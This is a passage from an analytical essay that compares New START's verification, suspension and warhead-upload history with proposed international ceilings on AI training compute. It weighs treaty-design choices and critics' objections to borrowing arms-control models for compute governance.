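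New START allowed a party to withdraw, with three months' notice, if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Johnson points out in *Sealing Pandora's Box* that it had no provision for suspension. To justify its suspension, Russia relied partly on a general rule of treaty law about fundamental changes of circumstances. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and treated each missed obligation as a further violation. Withdrawal would have freed both sides from the limits, whereas the suspension ended the checking and left the United States bound.

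### Three yearly findings

*United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* reports that in its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia listed 540 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,549 warheads, one below the warhead limit. The US Senate had required a report on Russian compliance every January, so the State Department had to reach a judgment whether or not it had data.

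| Year judged | Evidence from the treaty | Finding on the limit of 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Data and notifications, no inspections | Unable to determine that Russia complied all year |
| 2023 | Notifications until 28 February | Russia "likely did not exceed" it |
| 2024 | None | Unable to determine; Russia may have exceeded it by a small number at times |

According to the Arms Control Association, the first of these reports recorded a concern about the limit but not a violation. The association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* gives the second report's finding and an American total of 1,419 at the time.

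The State Department was highly confident that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty limits in 2024. It thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year, and called the possibility that Russia had exceeded it a "serious compliance concern". The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* had predicted that each side would become less confident about the other's warhead count without notifications and inspections.

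### Why 1,549 is harder to judge than 1,419

Suppose analysts estimate a warhead total from satellite images and other intelligence, and about two-thirds of their estimates fall within 30 warheads of the true number. If their errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true total is above 1,550 depends heavily on the estimate.

| Estimated warheads | Chance that the true total exceeds 1,550 |
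|---|---|
| 1,419 | Almost none |
| 1,500 | 5% |
| 1,540 | 37% |
| 1,549 | 49% |

The analysts are equally skilled in every row. They can judge without any inspections that a country with 1,419 warheads is complying, but for a country with 1,549 their judgment is little better than chance.

Ordinary movements make this worse. Russia's declared total had risen by 75 in the six months before its last declaration. Reloading a single submarine after long maintenance can account for most of such a rise, since one Russian class carries 16 missiles with up to four warheads each, or up to 64 warheads. Unless Russia had first unloaded something else, such a reload would have put it over the limit until it did so. Notifications would have reported both moves. The State Department's public report doesn't give the basis for its suspicion about parts of 2024, but a change of this kind would be consistent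 with it.

The State Department concedes that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that American officials used only national technical means to reach their finding on 2024. Those means could evidently rule out a large excess but not a small one.

### Since February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump called it a good idea, but the United States gave no formal answer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump wanted a new treaty instead. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal.

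Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The American under secretary of state for arms control had meanwhile said that the United States kept "non-deployed nuclear capacity" it could use if the president chose. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding. A State Department official said later in February he knew of no such understanding, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

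In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed what such an understanding would be worth. Lewis suspected that American submarines would start leaving port with more warheads and that Russia would have no way of knowing. Without agreed definitions, each government could also decide for itself which weapons counted as deployed.

Little had changed by August, when a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, a Russian envoy blamed the failure to extend the treaty on Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". The envoy overlooked a legal obstacle, since New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used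 in 2021. They could now only observe the limits informally.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". But Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their statement. The statement also had no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump also said he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI.

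### A limit that applied for one day

Besides lacking definitions, the Moscow Treaty set a limit of 2,200 warheads that applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. A government could have had 5,000 warheads on 30 December, met the limit the next day, and gone back to 5,000 on 1 January without a violation, because the limit did not apply before the last day and the treaty would have expired after it.

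A yearly compute ceiling has a milder form of this problem. If Developer A used all 100,000 of its chips for training from 1 January, it would not exceed its ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP until late May. Until then, a regulator could see the training but could not call it a breach.

The drafters could instead apply the ceiling to total use over the previous 365 days, recalculated every day. If Developer A had used its full allowance evenly over the past year, any sudden increase would immediately put it over the ceiling. Requiring a minimum share for outside customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would have a similar effect. If that share had to be at least 60% at all times, the company would break the rule on the first day it moved all its chips to training.

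### Upload: how many warheads, and how fast

New START did not limit stored warheads, so either side could quickly increase its deployed warheads by putting stored ones back on missiles and bombers that had room, a process known as upload.

Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control*, a study for the PIR Center in Moscow, offers a formula for how far this could go. As printed, it uses one symbol both for the load of a single missile and for the load of all missiles of a type. The idea is that two things limit upload, the room on the missiles and the stock of warheads, so a sensible reading is

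warheads after upload = the smaller of (missiles × most warheads each can carry) and (warheads available).

The formula works the same way for bombers and their weapons. Russia's missiles and bombers had room for 3,205 warheads in 2021. But Russia had only about 1,570 deployed and 870 in reserve, so it could have deployed about 2,440 in the short term.

For the United States, Semenov gives 3,470 in the text and 3,242 in a chart. The difference of 228 comes from the bombers, whose subtotal in the chart is 850 weapons, although the weapons listed add up to 622. Both totals are about twice the 1,750 warheads that the United States actually had deployed at the time.

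The Federation of American Scientists published newer estimates when the treaty expired, and these also say something about speed.

| Force | Possible addition | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Days or weeks for weapons stored at the bases |
| US submarines | 400–500; 800–900 in theory | Many months |
| US ICBMs | Up to 400 | Slower than submarines; several years to refill 50 empty silos |
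| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Relatively quick |
| Russian submarines | 200–300 | No estimate |
| Russian ICBMs | About 400 | No estimate |

Both arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation considers a full upload highly unlikely. A submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads gives commanders fewer options, because they can't fire just a few warheads. Live weapons on bombers would be more exposed to accidents and terrorists. Loading the bombers would not have counted as an increase under New START's bomber rule.

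Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned senators in February 2026 that Russia could sprint ahead in a race to upload warheads. By the Federation's figures, the United States has at least as much room to grow as Russia, so her warning is more plausible as a claim about speed than about final totals.

### The same move with chips

Suppose Developer A spreads its yearly allowance evenly over the year. It trains on 40,000 chips at 40% utilisation and serves customers with the other 60,000. If it moved all 100,000 to training, its training rate would rise 2.5 times, from about 1.4 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days instead of 73.

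That is a larger jump than either country could make with its warheads, and the company could begin within hours because the chips that would do the extra training are already powered and running. A country would have to move stored warheads, call submarines back to port and refill silos. If the company had removed the fast links between groups of its serving chips, as discussed earlier, a single large training run would gain much less from those chips.

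Such a large switch would be hard to hide, because everyone who relied on those 60,000 chips would lose service. A smaller switch might go unnoticed. If Developer A moved 6,000 serving chips to training, it would train 15% faster, and customers might notice only slower answers.

The possible jump also grows as a company adds chips, because a ceiling on training alone doesn't limit how many chips it can have. With 400,000 chips and the same ceiling, Developer A would still train on the equivalent of 40,000, and could speed up training tenfold by switching all its chips to it.

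### Who says whether it was an error or a breach?

For 2024, the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections, meetings, notifications and data, but recorded only a concern about the warhead limit. It also found that none of this threatened American national security. Separating these judgements was a careful way to handle a possible small excess of warheads, but they were one party's opinion of the other. As late as December 2024, Russia repeated that it was keeping to the limits and declined to discuss the American doubts.

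Johnson argued that the United States should keep observing the limits after they expired, even if Russia exceeded them, unless the excess gave Russia a significant military advantage.

A regulator will face the same question about Developer A. Suppose the company declares 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP for the year and the regulator estimates 5.1 × 10^26, with a possible error of 5% either way. The company may have cheated, or the meters may have read high. If the regulator has the burden of proof, Developer A can exceed the ceiling by about 5% without much risk, but if the company has it, Developer A must stop about 5% short. The drafters need to assign the burden of proof before the first disputed reading, because afterwards each side will want the rule that favors its own case.

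They could also decide in advance what happens when the data stop. Russia's suspension added nothing to its official warhead count. If a regulator instead counted chips as running at peak speed from the moment their meters stopped reporting, Developer A's 100,000 chips would use up a year's allowance in about 58 days. After that, the company would be over its ceiling by rule, and nobody would have to guess what the chips had been doing.

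Within a country, a regulator could make these decisions and a court could review them, but between countries there may be nobody to do either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, makes this its first objection. In the plan's example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while in use, and American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The essay argues that governments sign agreements to replace this kind of contest, and cites the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes.

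One of the plan's authors replied that its loose arrangement would still be much better than no deal, and invited suggestions for a better one. That answers the claim that the plan is worthless, but governments may still hesitate to sign it because the penalty that backs up the bargaining is so severe.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

That penalty is Plan A's answer to a sudden breakout. If the deal fails, the computing power added since then is destroyed, partly through kill switches that the rival controls, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the arrangement described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be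 in Canada, and its chips would depend on American messages. If either government caught the other cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

Plan A pauses software improvements around 2030 but lets the number of chips grow. By Forethought's reading, the world's computing power would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. At that rate, a burst that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

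For the threat to work, a government would therefore have to detect the violation and destroy the data centres within days at most, before the cheater finished or copied its results elsewhere. The cheater might also have disabled the kill switches or sent troops to guard the sites.

Forethought worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that keeps each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here discourage the injured side from enforcing the deal. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and keep them. To prevent the cheater from rebuilding quickly, an attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Each country would keep some chips in storage out of its rival's reach,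 and the United States would have ten times as many of these as China, so China would come out of the exchange relatively weaker.

This objection looks strong for small violations. No government would wreck its own economy over a disputed 5% on a meter reading, and a cheater would know that. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can show whether missiles have been launched, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A workable plan would need milder penalties for ordinary breaches, such as deducting the excess from the next year's allowance.

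Forethought suggests starting the other way round, by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. It admits that larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller, cleverer ones, and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware. Its main argument is that governments could add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had.

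### Fixed terms and ways out

An agreement should give parties a lawful way to leave and give the others time to react. Finke recommends that a compute agreement last five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

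Under extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on how fast a country outside the agreement could catch up, since the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months. This reasoning does not cover an outsider that already has a large fleet of chips serving customers, because it could switch those chips to training within hours. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building leading AI.

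Scher and colleagues' draft would make withdrawal much harder. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to help the others certify that it could no longer train or run dangerous AI systems. The country would in effect give up its AI infrastructure, and the other parties could act against it if it resumed dangerous work. This closes the gap that an ordinary withdrawal clause leaves, but a government that expects to need to withdraw may refuse to sign. Russia's suspension also shows that a government can stop cooperating without formally withdrawing.

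A fixed term is easier to accept and simple to verify, because everyone knows when it ends. Finke notes its weakness: developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the last months preparing. Developer A could stockpile chips and training data, then start a large run the day after the agreement ends. The US Congress prepared similarly for the end of New START. In July 2025, seven months before the treaty expired, it provided $62 million for work to reopen the disabled submarine tubes, beginning after 1 March 2026.

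## Whether the arms-treaty model fits compute: the dispute

Several specialists reject the assumption, made by the designs discussed so far, that arms treaties are a sensible model for limiting compute. Some of their objections apply to every limit on compute, including the per-run thresholds in most current proposals. Others apply only to a ceiling on a developer's or country's total compute.

### "Count-and-cap" as a category error

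Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), they call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons suited to "count-and-cap verification logic". In their view AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over what goes into it: chips, factories, talent and energy. One model can help a lawyer, a scammer and a protein designer on the same day, and an inspector counting equipment would notice no difference. (A note in the journal version discloses that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, which the authors then edited.)

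The example is a good argument against limiting what people do with AI. It has less force against a ceiling on training, since a run of 10^26 FLOP uses the same share of Developer A's allowance whatever customers later do with the model. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also compare AI to electricity but reach a different conclusion. They point out that Cold War negotiators often limited something visible instead of the thing that worried them. Several treaties restricted whole classes of missile because a rule covering only nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. Lamberth and Scharre think that restricting large-scale compute could work the same way, and still work despite some leaks, because a violator needs a great many chips to gain much.

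Dodge and Hochberg go further, writing that chip-hours, trained models, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". For chip-hours, this is hard to reconcile with their own remedy, strict export controls on hardware, on access through cloud services and on chips already in circulation. Nobody could enforce those controls without knowing where the chips are and who rents them. They concede that current enforcement is poor. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over the stated destination of servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take this as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but it counts at least as much against export controls, which the buyer's government has no duty to help enforce.

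Part of the objection still holds, mainly against limits on totals. A ceiling on all of a developer's chips would also restrict the hospitals and banks that use them, unless a regulator can separate training from other work. A per-run threshold would not affect those users because they never do training runs that large.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China "intends to cheat". They write that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and what they call an extremely poor Soviet and Russian record.

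That record varies with the treaty. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts three treaties between Washington and Moscow with extensive inspections: START I, New START and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. Baker finds only one allegation of secret, serious cheating under these treaties, an American charge that Russia had developed and flight-tested a missile the INF Treaty banned. The two sides accused each other more often under agreements with few means of checking compliance. If China did set out to cheat, the danger would be the same for a per-run threshold as for a total, and its size would depend on the inspections.

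They also argue that China would benefit if everyone slowed down, because it is behind in AI, and this point is harder to answer. An equal limit on totals requires the country with more to give up more, as START I's limit on throw-weight required of the Soviet Union. Suppose American developers could perform ten times as much training as a ceiling allows, and Chinese developers could perform twice as much as it allows. The United States would give up nine-tenths of its capacity and China half. A per-run threshold would restrict the leader less, because the leader could still carry out more runs.

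Unequal totals could preserve the American lead, but Salib argues that China would reject them. Salib wants Washington to use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. If that threat rests on American control of chips and chipmaking tools, it will weaken over time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this control has a half-life of five to ten years. They would use those years to try to stay ahead, whereas Salib would use the leverage to get an agreement.

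### Physical measurements and secrets

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, base their doubts on measurement. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical readings that trained experts can check for themselves. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to read the internal workings of neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz still favour arms control for military AI, and want AI researchers to help develop the missing tools.

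A compute limit partly avoids this objection because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. But these measurements indicate danger only indirectly. Two models can each take 10^26 FLOP to train and differ greatly in what they can do, and inspectors could not tell from a chip count which one is dangerous. A warhead count also ignores differences in accuracy and explosive power, but every warhead counted can destroy a city. The indirect link between compute and danger is an equal weakness for per-run thresholds and totals.

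The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe worry more that inspections would expose secrets. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors could not tell the two apart without seeing algorithms, training data and plans for using the systems. Governments accepted inspections of nuclear power plants, they argue, because inspecting one reveals little about a country's armed forces. They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by running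 it on separate hardware.

Inspectors enforcing a compute limit do not have to distinguish military training from civilian training, since both count. Counting chips and rating each at its peak speed would reveal little about how they are used, but metering training would reveal what each chip was doing, including those used by the army or an intelligence agency. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is therefore strongest against a metered total, which requires an account of every chip throughout the year. Inspectors enforcing a per-run threshold can ignore a cluster too small to complete a forbidden run, provided that it is not being used together with other clusters.

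### What a fixed total is worth two years later

Developers keep finding better methods and data, so the compute needed for a given result falls every year. The earlier examples used a threefold yearly improvement, an estimate based on models up to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists an estimate that the compute needed for pretraining halves every 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold improvement a year.

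Estimates that include the later stages of training are higher and much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an estimate of about twentyfold, with a range from 2 to 200.

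If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a ceiling of B FLOP allows as much after t years as a ceiling of B × g^t FLOP allows today. The table applies this to Developer A's yearly ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Improvement per year | What the ceiling is worth after two years, in today's FLOP | Ceiling that would keep its worth unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (Epoch AI's low end) | 2 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
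| 3-fold (older estimate) | 4.5 × 10^27 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | 2 × 10^29 | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI's high end) | 1.25 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^23 |

At the tenfold rate, the ceiling would have to fall by 99% in two years just to keep Developer A where it is. If the regulator counted chips at their peak speed, the number allowed would drop from 16,000 to 160. By comparison, START I's warhead limit fell by about a third between the treaty's third and seventh years.

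Such a small allowance is also harder to police. Scher and Thiergart note that at the threefold rate, a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. They conclude that inspectors must either keep extending their monitoring to smaller clusters or monitor a great deal of compute from the start. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves groups of 16 chips unmonitored, and ten such groups would equal an allowance of 160 chips.

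The best reply is that a ceiling might itself slow these improvements, because some methods help large models far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, but perhaps only 20-fold for tiny training runs of 10^16 FLOP. Much of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with scale. Part of the measured progress may therefore reflect developers using more compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly predicts lower returns to AI research if compute stays fixed or grows slowly.

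This reduces the problem but probably does not remove it. Developers under a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would keep the gains they had already made from working at that scale. Epoch AI also cautions that the evidence on scale comes from small experiments, with the results extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho observes that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

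MIRI's figure needs a further adjustment. It measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Developers can catch up through distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If every developer were under the same ceiling, nobody would be training much larger models for others to copy. The best permitted model would then probably improve more slowly than catch-up rates suggest, although a small secret project could still copy it with little compute.

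These objections also apply to per-run limits. A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP loses its force at the same rate as a yearly ceiling. A total does cover the experiments developers run to find better methods, which a per-run threshold does not restrict, although Barnett's results suggest that many of those experiments need little compute. The drafters would have to lower either kind of limit regularly, and they could not write the schedule in advance, because the table's lowest and highest rates give ceilings after two years that differ by a factor of 625.

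### What the nuclear record supports

Baker's review is the most careful case for borrowing from nuclear verification. It covers nuclear non-proliferation treaties, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arms, and nuclear test bans. In each group, Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest widely used verification system. States are known to have attempted at most a few serious violations under these systems, and inspectors or intelligence agencies detected all of them.

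The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if there were three attempts, a system that catches only half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching them all. There is even less evidence for limits on totals. Baker notes that neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep far more weapons than it was allowed, and calls the systems "untested" in that sense. The inspections may have deterred both governments, or neither may have wanted the extra weapons. Detection also doesn't protect a treaty from a government that stops the inspections, as Russia did under New START.

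Weaker inspection systems have failed. The IAEA's original inspections concentrated on declared sites, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones that the inspections missed. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, governments gave the agency more power to look for undeclared sites. A register of declared chips could likewise miss undeclared ones.

Baker's "qualified optimism" about AI applies only to training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and only to verification. The review leaves open whether a treaty would be desirable or whether governments would agree on one. Its method is to list the foreseeable obstacles (secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal authority and precedent) and ask whether nuclear negotiators overcame anything as hard. Baker concludes that AI's obstacles would shrink to a manageable size under two conditions:

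- Engineers must develop ways to check chips that protect users' secrets, resist tampering and cost an acceptable amount.
- Governments must set up an incomplete system early and give it powers they can extend quickly.

History supports the second condition better than the first. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's declared nuclear facilities. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The first condition depends on technology that is still immature, as the earlier discussion of chip security showed. That condition matters most for a metered total, because a chip's own records would be the most direct evidence of how much training it had done.

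### Scoring the treaties

Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure verification in *Trust but Quantify* by scoring 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using a database kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. START I came first with 58.69, followed by New START with 56.84, the INF Treaty with 53.74 and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal with 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82.

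The score combines six features of each agreement. It gives the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access, less to whether inspections happen automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover, and the least to the inspectors' independence and provisions on national technical means. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and their online tool lets users change them. The work came out of a two-day event in April 2026, so a gap of under two points between START I and New START means little.

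The two treaties with the best-known aggregate ceilings also had unusually strong rules for checking them, but the ranking does not show that the ceilings caused this. The INF Treaty came close behind, and it was a complete ban with no ceiling. The six features also leave out whether inspectors ever made a visit or caught a violation, and whether a treaty reduced the number of weapons.

Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both governments had the same reasons and the same ability to demand checks. More dangerous weapons tended to have stronger verification, but only by about 14 points on average, and biological weapons are an obvious exception. For AI, the researchers expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by set events to be easier to obtain than deep access to systems and training data. That would favour counting chips over metering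 training.

The conditions for such treaties were unusual, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START was one of two treaties from the 2010s with verified compliance. A compute ceiling would therefore need a kind of agreement that governments have almost stopped making.

### Daley's three warnings

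In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections would help because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The negotiators failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws three warnings from this kind of history and tests them on an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs and let the other side monitor them.

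**Checking compliance can also expose secrets.** Someone checking a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do national security work. A metered total makes this worse because it requires an account of all that work. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing checks that reveal little beyond whether a party complied and that let the inspected side confirm what information left the building. The covers on re-entry vehicles did something similar for missiles. Daley says it remains conjecture whether anyone can do the same for compute against a hostile government.

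**Better monitoring can also make spying easier.** Software that detects a forbidden run can also be used to infer sensitive information from harmless-looking reports. A series of total figures might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the figures and analyse them years later with stronger AI. A yearly figure would reveal less than the fortnightly ones Dean and Larsen suggest, but it would give much later warning of a breach.

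**Politicians decide how much verification is enough.** In the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions, and each side chose the ones that suited it. Opponents of a compute limit could likewise treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the limit is unverifiable. This problem is worse for a low per-run threshold, because a single hidden run breaks the rule, whereas parties to a limit on total compute can agree that an excess of, say, 2% does not matter.

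Daley's main claim is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which raises doubts about its compliance. Critics in the other country use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. This cycle is plausible, but governments have escaped it before. Under New START, the United States and Russia each accepted up to 18 inspections a year, at bases far more sensitive than an earthquake zone. Daley recommends that experts from both countries test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

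Writing from the nuclear side, Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, similarly advises avoiding worst-case thinking, settling the definitions, and doing the technical work even while an agreement looks unlikely. Such preparation cannot give the parties a reason to agree. Daley concedes that some arms treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that each could destroy the other. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the leader might see no reason to accept any limit, whether on single runs or on total compute.

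### Two governments and several companies

The governments that signed the arms treaties owned the weapons and commanded the people who operated them, whereas private companies lead in AI. This is one of three differences that Fujimoto and Benz take from a 2023 essay by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. The others are that AI is digital and changes faster than diplomats negotiate. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules for them.

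Rented chips make a developer's total especially hard to check. Suppose Developer A buys 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training from each of three cloud companies. Its total of 6 × 10^26 is a fifth more than its yearly ceiling, but each cloud company has seen only a third of that total. To detect the excess, someone has to know that the three customers are the same firm and add up their accounts. A per-run threshold avoids this problem as long as each run stays with one cloud company, because that company can compare the run with the threshold on its own.

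A national total avoids much of the difficulty. If the United States had a ceiling of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, chips could pass between American companies without changing the sum. Washington could give four developers 5 × 10^26 each, or divide the total another way. This is the closest equivalent to freedom to mix, with companies in place of missiles, submarines and bombers. The comparison fails when a fifth company appears. The other four would have to drop to 4 × 10^26 each to give it an equal share, and unlike the Navy, they can sue, lobby or move abroad. Cross-border rentals would also remain a problem, since a Chinese developer using chips in an American data centre could fall under either country's total.

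Treaties have dealt with private industry before, though critics sometimes write as if none had. IAEA inspectors have worked in commercial nuclear plants for decades, yet Dodge and Hochberg, for example, assert that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. Baker recounts that countries without nuclear weapons feared the inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage, and that nuclear-armed countries eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. Baker also quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970.

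The precedent is stronger for counting chips than for examining what they do. Nuclear inspectors mostly account for material, and a chip inspector with a list of serial numbers would do similar work. An inspector who has to decide whether a computing job is training an AI model would see much more of the company's business, and perhaps the work of hospitals, banks and government agencies that use the same building's computers.
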